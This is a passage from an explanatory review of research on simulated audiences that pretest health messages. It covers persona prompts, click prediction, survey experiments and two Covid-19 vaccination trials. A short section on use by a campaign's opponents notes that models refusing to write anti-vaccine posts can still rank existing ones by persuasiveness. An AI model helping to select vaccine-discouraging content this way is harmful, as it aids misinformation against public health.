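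The written comments were not much better. Before fine-tuning, Llama answered with some form of "I'm not sure" in 80 percent of cases, which would be useless to staff looking for objections. Fine-tuning raised the average similarity in meaning between its comments and the real ones from 0.28 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are small models, and larger ones may write more varied comments but could still miss what real readers object to.

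### Which parts of a message persuade

A study from Stony Brook University came closer to the task of choosing between drafts. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Personalized Public Messaging*, Das, Bearfield and Mueller (2025) used conjoint analysis, a method from market research. Respondents see two messages at a time and say which is more persuasive. The analyst then uses many such choices to work out how much each component contributes. The team made 153 messages by combining 17 versions of a core argument for masks and distancing with three options for comparing the reader's county with another and three for a story about what happened elsewhere. They made another 153 about voting.

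GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the messages while playing five personas per topic. For Covid-19, these ranged from a person who actively resists health mandates to one who fully complies. The team then recruited 2,040 Americans to judge the Covid-19 messages only. Each picked the persona that fitted them best and made the same kind of choices as the models.

The main results were the same for people and models. The core argument mattered most, the story came second, and the comparison between counties mattered little. In both groups, success stories scored higher than failure stories, and the version of the core argument with the most local statistics scored highest. For all five personas, the study reports "very strong correlations" between the human and GPT-4 values across the 23 component versions. Simulating one persona with GPT-4 cost $15.48, compared with $1,200 for 400 human participants.

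This is encouraging, but the study has no simple baseline either. Most of the 17 core arguments build on one another, from a plain request to a message that compares three local figures with national ones. Ranking the messages by how many statistics they contain might reproduce much of the human ranking without any language model. All five groups also had similar preferences, so the correlations do not show that the model can distinguish what persuades opponents of mandates from what persuades supporters. The paper's summary describes the strongest opponents as preferring minimal information, which is inconsistent with its results, in which every group preferred the most detailed version.

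The method would also have missed the kind of problem that made the British lockdown poster fail. The winning core argument told residents that their county was at risk because 24 percent of them lacked a high school diploma and 70 percent were minorities. Some readers might well resent this, but when asked to choose between two messages, they can't say that neither should go out.

### From stated opinions to reactions and clicks

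Readers can call a message persuasive and then ignore it, so researchers have also tried to predict reactions. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) showed 56 invented social media posts about politics and everyday life to 1,511 people in Serbia. Participants said whether they would like, dislike, comment on, share or ignore each post. These survey answers are still what people say they would do.

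The team then tested 27 language models with personas built from the participants' other answers. The models overestimated how strongly people react. People ignored 30 percent of the posts and disliked 20 percent, whereas the simulated respondents ignored 17 percent and disliked 36 percent. A health agency would want to know about indifference, since people ignore messages more often than they take offense at them.

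A second test covered only posts that a participant had liked or disliked. GPT-5.2 was right 67.0 percent of the time, slightly less than the 69.7 percent it would have scored by always answering "like." Its Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.29. Like kappa, this measure is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer, so GPT-5.2's predictions contained some information. A simple classifier that counts words in the post and the persona scored 0.36, although it had the advantage of training on the participants' reactions to other posts. GPT-5.2 identified 61.5 percent of the real dislikes, but more than half of the dislikes it predicted were wrong. Adding attitudes and habits to the demographic persona made almost no difference for the two best models.

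In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026), who work for the company Sigmine, tested how well language models predict real readers' clicks. They used archived experiments by Upworthy, a news site that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. When asked which of two headlines it would click, the small model Qwen3-8B picked the more successful one 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on clicks from earlier experiments, it was right 86.5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, was right 72.1 percent of the time without fine-tuning, slightly less often than a simple classifier trained on the clicks.

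One reason for the gap was that the small model, when asked, preferred headlines with question marks, which tended to lose. In one pair about a superhero with a mental illness, both the small model and Opus chose the headline ending in "What gives?", which 0.27 percent of readers clicked, compared with 1.20 percent for the other headline.

The 86.5 percent accuracy applies to pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates. Accuracy would be lower for close pairs, but choosing the wrong one would also make little difference. A bigger obstacle for health agencies is the amount of training data, which included more than 7,500 sets of headlines, while the Walmart megastudy tested only 22 messages. The benefit also varied with the behavior being predicted. The fine-tuned model predicted how long people would watch a video correctly only about 56 percent of the time, against 50 percent for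 guessing. Clicking on a headline takes a second, so a model trained to predict clicks may be little help in predicting whether a message will get people to go to a pharmacy.

Personas may even make predictions worse. In *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, Maiorano (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite score headlines from 190 Upworthy experiments, either as a panel of ten demographic personas or as a generic reader. With GPT-4.1, the panel picked the winning headline in 42 percent of the experiments and the generic reader in 62 percent. With Gemini, the figures were 39 and 55 percent. The study tested only one panel, on experiments with clear winners. In a less controlled comparison of Reddit titles, the panel did better. Maier and colleagues had also found the opposite for consumer products, where leaving out personal traits made Gemini much worse at ranking.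 Because a plain prompt costs almost nothing to run, an agency that tests a persona panel should run one alongside it.

### Averages, rankings and individuals

A county that sends everyone the same text needs the right ranking of its drafts. A model can predict individual ratings poorly and still rank messages well, because individual quirks largely cancel out in an average. In the picture ratings that Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad studied, the expected agreement between two viewers was 0.19 to 0.47, but between the averages of two groups of 23 to 34 viewers it was 0.84 to 0.96. The kappas of 0.24 to 0.30 therefore don't rule out using the smokers' twins to rank messages.

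Errors that all simulated respondents share, such as overrating messages that contain question marks, do not cancel out when their ratings are averaged. Knowing the individuals well does not solve this. Simulated twins that perfectly copied how generously each resident rates messages, and nothing else, would predict individual ratings fairly well but give every draft the same average.

The health studies provide little direct evidence on how well simulated readers rank messages. Qadri and colleagues scored predictions for individuals, and Das and colleagues compared message components instead of whole messages. The test in which the smokers' twins picked the top messages comes closest, but generous raters may explain part of its result. Even simulated rankings that matched human rankings perfectly would be limited by the weak link between perceived message effectiveness and behavior.

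Average ratings matter when an agency has a fixed standard, such as dropping every draft that scores below 3. A model that rates drafts half a point too high would let bad ones through, and the agency could not detect this without some human ratings. Giving the model a persona does not reliably make its averages more accurate. After Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad corrected their model's scores with human ratings, a prompt without a persona came slightly closer than persona prompts to the average human ratings of photographs, but not of paintings. Personas may also help least where readers differ most, since *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* found simulation most reliable for groups whose members answer alike.

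Individual predictions are useful when each person can receive a different message. A smoking app could ask new users to rate a few messages and then use a digital twin to choose the next ones, which is the use Han and colleagues have in mind. The need for earlier ratings is less of a drawback there, because users supply them as they use the app. The app can also record whether people smoke less after receiving the chosen messages, which is a better test of the twins than another rating.

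## Simulated audiences tested against message experiments

The strongest evidence for simulated audiences comes from randomized message experiments. Most of these experiments end with a questionnaire, so they usually measure effects on attitudes or intentions.

To simulate an experiment, researchers run a separate simulated audience for each condition. In the invented county, 300 simulated residents could read the flu reminder and say how likely they are to get a shot, while another 300 answer the same question without the reminder. If the averages are 3.96 and 3.70, the simulated treatment effect is 0.26 points. Subtracting removes any error that both groups share, but not an error that depends on the message, such as a tendency for simulated residents to give higher answers after reading a message with a question mark.

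### Seventy survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tried this on a large scale in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, filing their plans in advance. The team had GPT-4 answer as simulated Americans in each condition, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

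The predicted and measured effects in the *Nature* study correlated strongly. In an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the same team (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalyzed the data released with the *Nature* study and reported a correlation of 0.81 for the 156 comparisons about which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis.

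GPT-4 might have done well because its training data included the results. To check this, the team separately analyzed studies that had not been published or posted by the model's training cutoff. The correlation remained high for these studies (0.90 in the working paper), which is hard to explain by memorization.

GPT-4 was also about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had found the same for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 experts and 0.07 for those of the older GPT-3.5.

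Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes two other results of the *Nature* study. Combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so an agency that runs a simulation should still record its staff's forecasts. Accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups but somewhat better for white and Republican samples.

### Effects about twice too large

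The simulated effects were about twice the size of the real ones. In a reanalysis, Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4's squared errors were only 10 percent smaller than those of a rule that predicts no effect for any message. To correct the sizes, they then multiplied all the predictions for each experiment by a constant estimated from the other experiments. This made GPT-4's squared errors 66 percent smaller than the rule's.

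A short formula shows why a single constant helps so much. Let *r* be the correlation between predicted and real effects, and let *s* be the typical size of the predicted effects divided by that of the real ones. The share of squared error that the predictions remove, compared with always predicting zero, is approximately

2*rs* − *s*².

If *r* is 0.81 and *s* is 1.56, the share is about 0.10. Its maximum is 0.81², or 0.66, when *s* equals *r*. Reducing *s* from 1.56 to 0.81 means multiplying every prediction by 0.52. The three published figures (the correlation, the small initial improvement and the large one after rescaling) are therefore all consistent with predicted effects about twice as large as they should be.

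Shao and colleagues also counted how many predictions were demonstrably within 0.20 standard deviations of the real effect. GPT-4's raw predictions passed this test for 58 of the 156 comparisons, while the rule that always predicts zero passed for 72. GPT-4's predictions did contain some information about the effects, since they passed for 16 of the 84 comparisons on which the rule failed, and a simulation that ignored the messages but had the same random error would have passed for only 1.6 on average.

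This tolerance is far too wide for vaccine reminders. In the Walmart megastudy, about 29 percent of people got vaccinated without a reminder, so 0.20 standard deviations is about 9 percentage points. The best of the 22 texts increased vaccination by 2.9 percentage points, so a prediction that none of them would have any effect would count as accurate for all 22.

### Choosing among similar drafts

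The *Nature* team built a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The correlations were lower for this archive, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because experts did badly at forecasting the vaccination megastudies.

One likely reason for the drop is that the messages in a megastudy resemble each other. Across 70 experiments on different subjects, a model can achieve a high correlation by distinguishing the kinds of message that change opinions from those that hardly do. In a megastudy, all the messages are meant to change the same outcome, and many are competent versions of the same idea. Pretests usually compare similar messages too, because an agency has normally discarded its weak ideas before it has drafts to test.

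Even a model whose errors stay the same size will have a lower correlation on similar messages. Suppose that each prediction, after rescaling, equals the real effect plus a random error. If the real effects have a standard deviation of *V* and the errors one of *E*, the correlation is

*r* = *V* / √(*V*² + *E*²).

A correlation of 0.81 implies that *E* is 0.72 times *V*. If the same model, with errors of the same size, predicts messages whose effects vary only a quarter as much, the correlation falls to 0.33. In the original set, the model would correctly order 97 percent of pairs whose effects differ by 2*V*, but only 60 percent of pairs whose effects differ by a quarter of *V*.

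The calculation may be too pessimistic, because a model could make similar errors about two similar drafts and still rank them correctly. But small changes in wording can introduce new errors. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched human ratings significantly less well, though the size of the drop differed between models.

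The invented county might get results like these for five drafts, in extra vaccinations per 100 recipients:

| Draft | Real effect | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| "A flu shot is reserved for you" | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| "Your free flu shot is ready" | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| A joke about the flu | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| A paragraph of statistics | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| A link to a leaflet | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.98, higher than anything in the *Nature* study. The simulation correctly puts the first two drafts far ahead of the rest, so a county that was about to send the leaflet would gain a lot from using it. But it ranks the second-best draft first. If the county texts that draft to 10,000 residents, it will expect 540 extra vaccinations and get 230, while the best draft would have brought 260. Halving all the simulated effects would lower the estimate to 270, which is much closer,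 but the county would still send the second-best draft.

The error in the estimate could do more harm than the wrong choice. The wrong choice loses a modest thirty vaccinations, but a county that orders vaccine and schedules pharmacists for 540 extra patients will waste much of the vaccine and the pharmacists' time.

### Messages that do nothing

Agencies also want to discard messages that have no effect, and simulated audiences are poor at identifying them. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025), in *A Large-Scale Replication of Scenario-Based Experiments in Psychology and Management*, repeated published experiments with language models as participants. The models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. But where the original study found no significant effect, the models produced a significant one in up to 83 percent of cases.

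If both figures applied to an agency's model, screening drafts with it would be no better than choosing them at random. Of ten drafts that work and ten that don't, the model would predict that about eight of each work, and the agency would discard about two of each. The model's actual accuracy may be a little higher than this, because some of the original studies may have been too small to detect an effect that exists.

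*The AI interviewer* summarizes an earlier version of the study, which tested GPT-4 on 154 experiments. The model reproduced 76 percent of main effects but only 47 percent of interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. An agency that wants to know whether a message works better on younger people than on older people is asking about an interaction.

False alarms are common partly because simulated respondents differ too little from each other. For example, the average scores of two drafts might differ by 0.1 points, with 300 respondents for each. If the respondents are real people whose answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference is about as large as its standard error and could easily be chance. If simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.4, the same difference is three times its standard error and is highly significant. Adding more simulated respondents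 makes this worse, because in a large enough sample any difference caused by a quirk of the model will be significant.

Newer models still have the problem. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) applied the protocol of Cui and colleagues to 15 studies, comparing GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a fourth general-purpose model with Chiron, a model built specifically to predict human behavior. The general-purpose models' responses varied too little within each condition and exaggerated the effects. Each of these models correctly identified only 2 to 5 null results, against 14 for Chiron, so each got at least 64 percent of the null results wrong. But Chiron detected only 20 of the real effects, while the others detected 29 to 31.

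Shao and colleagues checked how often GPT-4's predictions matched the human results in the *Nature* archive on whether a difference was significant. The two matched in 91 or 110 of the 156 comparisons, depending on how the researchers calculated the uncertainty of the predictions. Predicting "not significant" every time would have matched in 93.

An agency can avoid some of this by setting a minimum useful effect instead of relying on statistical significance. Shao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an experiment in which some of the 4,003 American participants were told that 79 percent of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message had no detectable effect on people's intentions to speak up about the issue. Sonnet's simulated effect was 0.028 standard deviations, with a margin of error that excluded zero, so an agency relying on significance would have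 approved the message, while one requiring at least 0.05 would have rejected it. But a minimum only works if the simulated effect sizes are roughly right, and the models in the *Nature* archive and in the Chiron comparison exaggerated them.

### Newer models and direct forecasts

Recent models are harder to test fairly. Hewitt told Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, that these models' training data include more of the published experiments and that some can search the web. Sonnet 5.5 recognized the global-warming experiment in all 20 attempts but could not reproduce the 79 percent figure without being shown it.

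Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, avoided this problem by using only papers whose results came out after each model's training cutoff. The models forecast effects directly from the plans researchers had filed for their trials, without simulating respondents or using the web. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, and its squared error was 47 percent lower than if it had always predicted zero. On the same papers, each one-unit increase in the effect predicted by Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 corresponded to an increase of 0.86 to 0.90 units in the real effect, so these models exaggerated only slightly.

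Much of the gain over GPT-4 may come from asking for a forecast instead of adding up simulated answers, but nobody can tell from these studies because they used different models on different experiments. A direct forecast also takes little effort, since an agency could give a model its full campaign plan and ask how many percentage points each draft will add, along with a range. In Vivalt's test, five of the six models gave ranges that contained the real result about as often as they should have, and forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors.

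Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. For a flu reminder under the conditions of the Walmart study, that would be 2.4 percentage points, which is more than the average text added. Its errors would probably be smaller for text reminders than for the varied economic programs in the sample, because reminders have small effects and its predictions may already reflect that. But to choose between drafts, it would have to detect differences of well under one percentage point.

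Newer models can also underestimate a message's effect. In the global-warming experiment, the message changed people's beliefs about what other Americans do and think by 0.351 standard deviations. Sonnet 5.5's simulated change was 0.065, less than a fifth as large, and the four other models that answered these questions also underestimated the change. An agency that halved every simulated effect, based on the *Nature* study, would have made this estimate even less accurate. The right correction evidently depends on the model and the outcome, and an agency needs human data to find it.

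Fine-tuning can also improve the predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On experiments left out of the training data, the best model's predictions were 36 percent closer to the distribution of human answers. A closer match to that distribution does not guarantee a better estimate of a message's effect.

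### Realistic answers and real behavior

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared simulated answers with real ones from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries were given one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action. The simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, only slightly more than the predictions of simple regressions. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions.

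An agency without experimental data might choose the prompt that gives the most realistic answers. When Li and Ji did this, they selected a prompt that included answers from similar real people. That prompt made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine cases, and Claude's error for action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

The errors were largest for action, which matters most to a vaccination campaign. Among real participants, belief in climate change and action were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's answers the correlation was 0.39, so the model apparently predicted action partly from belief. When the researchers removed the persuasive force from a message about scientific consensus, the model's estimate of its effect on action rose by 3.5 points. These models are weaker than current ones, so the size of the errors may be out of date, but the warning about choosing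 a prompt by how realistic its answers look does not depend on that size.

Results look better for field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday settings. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 experiments from the economics literature, with about 78 percent accuracy. *Simulating Public Opinion*, which describes a version with 319 experiments, reports that GPT-4 chose among possible outcomes and did worse on studies about gender or from non-Western countries. GPT-4 could choose the right outcome without estimating the effect precisely, and its training data may have included accounts of some of these published experiments. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) used vaccination trials in Ghana and Sweden and concluded that simulated participants do not show how large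 a treatment's effect is.

### Use by a campaign's opponents

The *Nature* team also found that GPT-4 could pick out social media posts likely to lower people's intention to get a Covid-19 vaccine. Many models refuse to write such posts, but Bickley points out that people can still use a model to rank existing ones.

Opponents of a campaign may gain more from simulated audiences than the health agency does. They can choose from a large and varied stock of posts, which probably differ more in effect than an agency's three or four polished reminders, and models are better at telling apart messages with very different effects. Opponents also don't have to order doses based on predicted uptake, so it hardly matters to them if the model doubles the size of every effect.

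## Simulated participants tested against two vaccination trials

The 70 experiments in the *Nature* study ended with questionnaires, but a vaccination campaign's success depends on how many people get the shot. In December 2026, Tommaso Batistoni, Raymond Duch and colleagues tested whether language models can predict that number. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* compares simulated and real participants in two Covid-19 vaccination trials, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. Both trials checked vaccinations against official records.

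### The two trials

*Financial incentives for COVID-19 vaccines in a rural low-resource setting* (Duch, Asiedu and colleagues, 2023) describes the Ghanaian trial, which covered 310 villages in six districts. The researchers sorted the villages into groups of four with similar populations, then randomly assigned each village in a group a different 45-second video. The placebo video was about solar power, and the health video gave standard information about the vaccine. The two cash videos began with the same health information, then one offered 20 cedis ($3) and the other 60 cedis ($10) for getting vaccinated within six weeks.

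In February 2022, interviewers showed the videos to 5,900 unvaccinated adults. A quarter of the participants in the health and cash villages saw the placebo instead. District health offices later confirmed whether 3,075 participants had received a first dose by the end of April.

| Video | Said they would get vaccinated | Vaccinated, among those with records |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power (placebo) | 71.0% | 28.4% |
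| Health information | 72.5% | 21.6% |
| 20 cedis | 81.7% | 40.7% |
| 60 cedis | 78.2% | 25.9% |

The 60-cedi offer raised intentions to get vaccinated by 7 percentage points but did not raise vaccinations, so anyone who pretested it by asking real villagers about their intentions would have approved it.

In the Swedish trial, reported in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned individuals instead of villages. Between May and July 2021, they surveyed 8,286 adults aged 18 to 49 from an online panel as vaccination opened to each age group. The control group received two reminders. One group was also offered 200 kronor (about $24) for getting vaccinated within 30 days. Three more groups each did a short task: listing four people who would benefit if they got vaccinated, writing arguments to convince someone else, or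 taking a quiz about the vaccine. A final group received no reminders.

According to national records, 71.6 percent of the control group had a first dose within 30 days, and the payment raised this by 4.2 percentage points. Writing arguments raised intentions to get vaccinated by 2.7 points, but none of the three tasks had a detectable effect on vaccinations.

### Five models and four kinds of training

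Batistoni's team tested GPT-4o and four smaller open-weight models (two sizes each of OLMo 2 and Qwen3), which anyone can download and train further. Each prompt described the trial, one participant's background and the treatment they received. The team then asked whether the participant got vaccinated and recorded the probability the model gave to "Yes" rather than "No."

The team randomly divided each trial into three parts. The first 20 percent was a pilot, representing the small trial an agency might be able to afford. Another 20 percent supplied human outcomes to combine with the models' predictions, and the remaining 60 percent was the held-out sample, whose results the models had to predict. In Sweden the pilot had 1,657 people and the held-out sample 4,972. In Ghana the team divided the trial without splitting villages, and the pilot had 623 people.

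The team used the open models in four ways: as released, after fine-tuning on other vaccination studies, after fine-tuning on the pilot, and after fine-tuning on the other studies and then the pilot. The other studies were eight experiments and six surveys, totalling 87,680 records. The team used GPT-4o only as released, because OpenAI does not disclose all the fine-tuning settings that other researchers would need to repeat the work.

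### Forecasts without a pilot

Without pilot data, the models' predicted vaccination rates were wrong by up to 75 percentage points. The smaller OLMo model predicted that about 2 percent of people in every Swedish group would get vaccinated, when the real figure was over 70 percent. Because its predictions were nearly the same for every group, it also predicted almost no effect for any treatment. Most of the Swedish treatments did have little effect, so its predicted effects were among the most accurate of any released model.

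Fine-tuning on other vaccination studies removed the largest errors in the predicted rates but did not make the predicted effects reliable. In the held-out Swedish sample, the payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The four tuned models predicted changes of +45, +20, +8 and −5 points. Depending on which model it used, an agency could have concluded that the payment would greatly increase vaccination or that it would reduce it.

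The models' predictions depended far too much on how the treatment was described. The description accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the variation in predictions from three of the four models, whereas the treatment itself accounted for only 0.2 percent of the variation in what real people did. The training data also included only two cash incentives with recorded vaccinations. One had raised vaccination by 1 point, and a labeling error made the other appear to have lowered it by 14 points. The models might therefore have learned more from a better collection of trials.

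### Had the models seen the results?

GPT-4o estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, the same as the published figure. That figure may have been in its training data, which ends in October 2023 according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), because the Swedish paper came out in October 2021. GPT-4o did much worse on the Ghanaian trial, which was published in November 2023, after the training data ends. It predicted that the offers of 20 and 60 cedis would lower vaccination by 5.5 and 3.9 points.

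Some evidence suggests this isn't memorization, though it looks like it. GPT-4o predicted that listing people who would benefit would add 5.7 points, while the published estimate was 1.4. OLMo 2's public training data include the Swedish paper, yet the released OLMo models predicted payment effects of only 0.2 and 0.5 points. GPT-4o may also have come close by chance, since a model predicting eight effects can easily do so for one or two of them.

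The larger Qwen model was even closer in Ghana. After training on other studies, it predicted gains of 13.5 points for 20 cedis and 11.3 for 60 cedis, and the held-out villages showed 13.3 and 11.2. It could have seen the paper too. Exposure to the general finding that cash worked might explain why it predicted gains from both offers, but its close match for 60 cedis must be partly luck, because the full trial found no benefit from that amount.

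Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, say a fair test requires "no training leakage," meaning that the data used to test a model must not appear in its training data. They recommend using models with published weights or dated training data, and testing them on material published later. The OLMo models appear to meet this condition for the Ghana trial, because 82 searches of their training data found no trace of the trial's paper. For that trial, the larger OLMo model, as released, predicted that the two cash offers would lower vaccination by 39 and 36 points.

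No model has seen an agency's unsent draft, so a good record on published trials may be weak evidence of how well a model will predict the draft's effect.

### What the models learned from a pilot

Fine-tuning on the pilot greatly improved the predicted vaccination rates. In Sweden, 83 percent of the predictions were within sampling error of the actual rates. But the pilot's own rates, used directly as forecasts, were equally accurate. The models had learned roughly how many people in each group got vaccinated in the pilot, along with the pilot's chance errors.

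The predicted effects were therefore also closer to the pilot's result than to the held-out sample's. In the Swedish pilot, the vaccination rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in the payment group than in the control group. The models trained only on the pilot predicted an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points, while the actual effect in the held-out sample was 4.7 points.

The Ghanaian pilot was much less reliable because people in the same village tended to make the same choice. If *m* people from one village have outcomes with a correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as

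*m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent people. The trial had about 13 participants with records per village and a correlation of 0.65, so each village was worth only about 1.5 independent people. With ten or eleven villages per video, the pilot had the equivalent of about 15 people for each. A few unusual villages could easily reverse a result.

For the 60-cedi offer, the pilot showed a drop of 6.9 points, while the held-out villages showed a gain of 11.2. After training on the pilot, two of the four models predicted a drop for the held-out villages and two predicted a small gain, with estimates from −5.4 to 3.4 points. The prompts named each participant's village, and the models had mostly memorized which pilot villages had high vaccination rates. This did not help them with new villages, so their predictions there reflected the pilot's effects only weakly.

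The held-out figure of 11.2 is not reliable either. When the team added the villages from the second 20 percent, the effect fell to about zero. In the full trial, the vaccination rate was slightly lower with the 60-cedi offer than with the placebo. The pilot may therefore have been more accurate on this offer than the sample used to judge the models.

### Two forecasts that need no model

The team compared the models with two simple forecasts. One used the pilot's estimated effects directly, and the other predicted no effect for any treatment. The table shows each forecast's root-mean-square error in percentage points. This is the square root of the average squared error across treatments.

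| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, as released | 2.3–24.7 | 2.0–44.5 |
| GPT-4o, as released | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Open models, trained on other studies | 8.0–19.1 | 1.1–22.1 |
| Open models, trained on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| Open models, trained on both | 1.3–3.3 | 3.8–8.3 |
| Pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect | 2.3 | 10.2 |

In Sweden, the models trained only on the pilot did no better than the forecast of no effect, and worse than the pilot itself. In Ghana, the models trained on both sources beat both simple forecasts, but the held-out results are so noisy that this is weak evidence that the models forecast better. Even a forecast of the true effects could have had an error of up to 14.3 points in Ghana and up to 3.5 in Sweden. The simple differences in vaccination rates from the full Ghanaian trial would have an error of about 8 points.

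Because of this noise, the table also can't prove that the models learned nothing about the treatments. A comparison with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, gives a clearer result. The team fitted regressions to the same training data and made 72 comparisons of accuracy on effects, group rates and individual outcomes. The fine-tuned language model was more accurate in one comparison and less accurate in 26, and the other 45 showed no clear difference. An agency that has already run a pilot would do better to analyze the data directly than to train a language model on it.

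### Why realistic answers are not enough

A simulation can predict vaccination rates well and still miss a treatment's effect, because the effect is usually a small difference between two much larger rates. In the Swedish trial, 71.6 percent of the control group and 75.6 percent of the payment group got vaccinated. A simulation that predicted 74 percent for both groups would be within 2.5 points of each rate but would show no effect.

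The Swedish models trained only on the pilot were the best at predicting who would get vaccinated, yet they underestimated the effect of the payment. Most of the differences between people have nothing to do with the treatment, so a model can predict them without accurately estimating the treatment's effect.

In the climate experiment that Li and Ji simulated, the correlation between errors in the simulated answers and errors in the simulated effects was 0.10 across 62 countries. Only three countries were among both the ten where GPT-4o-mini's answers were most realistic and the ten where its effects were most accurate. Chance alone would produce an overlap of one or two.

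Conversely, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that digital twins can reproduce average effects while providing little information about which people differ from the average. Shuffling simulated answers among the people in each treatment group, for example, would leave every group average unchanged but destroy any match with individuals. An agency therefore has to check a model on the quantity the agency wants to estimate.

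### Small gains in precision

Predictions about individuals can still make a trial's estimates more precise when researchers combine them with real outcomes. In Sweden, training on the pilot alone improved precision as much as enlarging the sample of 1,657 people by 6 to 15 percent, or up to about 250 people. GPT-4o, without extra training, gave gains equivalent to a sample 6 to 11 percent larger.

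Most of this information came from answers to four questions about attitudes to vaccination in the Swedish survey. A logistic regression using only those answers and the treatment group gave gains of 9 to 15 percent. In every treatment group, it came within 3 percentage points of the best language model.

The gains also depended on using the models' probabilities. When the team replaced each probability with a "Yes" or "No" drawn at random from it, as if a simulated respondent had answered, the average gain from the models trained only on the pilot fell from 10 percent to 2 percent. A person with a 70 percent chance of getting vaccinated and one with a 90 percent chance will usually both be recorded as "Yes," which hides the difference.

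In Ghana, the team found no reliable gain. The participants' recorded traits were poor predictors of which villages would have high vaccination rates, and the sample to be combined with the predictions came from only 45 villages. Spreading the same number of participants across all the available villages would have reduced the standard error by 31 to 41 percent. For an agency planning a trial in villages, where it recruits may matter far more than which model it uses.

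### Old models and few messages

The results come from only two trials, and the models were not the strongest available in December 2026. The open models were fairly small, and the team turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode so that its first word would be the answer. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT in February. Newer models might do better, as GPT-6 Astra did when Vivalt asked for direct forecasts of economic experiments.

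Few of the eight treatments resemble the drafts that an agency would pretest. Three offered cash, three gave people a task, one withheld reminders, and only one, the Ghanaian health video, was a plain message. None of the five treatments without cash had a detectable effect in the held-out samples, so the study can't show whether a model would identify a message that works.

The team recommends registering simulated predictions before a trial begins and using models whose training data are known. In the invented county, the health department could record a forecast for each flu reminder, text the drafts to random groups of residents, and compare the forecasts with vaccination records. It should also record a forecast of no effect, to see whether the model's forecasts are more accurate.

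## Survey comparisons and the misrepresentation of underserved groups

Opinion surveys cover many more questions and kinds of people than message experiments, although they can't show how a message affects people. Because of this wider coverage, comparing simulated answers with survey results shows which groups' answers a simulated audience gets wrong. This matters because health campaigns often most need to reach underserved groups, which health services reach poorly because of poverty, language, disability, discrimination or distance.

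### Accuracy in national polls

In 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Such answers are dangerous in a pretest. If 70 percent of older residents understand a flu reminder but 98 percent of the simulated ones do, the pretest gives the health department no reason to look for the 30 percent who don't.

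GPT-4 did somewhat better for Republican samples in the *Nature* study, but that study measured the effects of messages as differences between conditions, so errors shared by both conditions cancel out.

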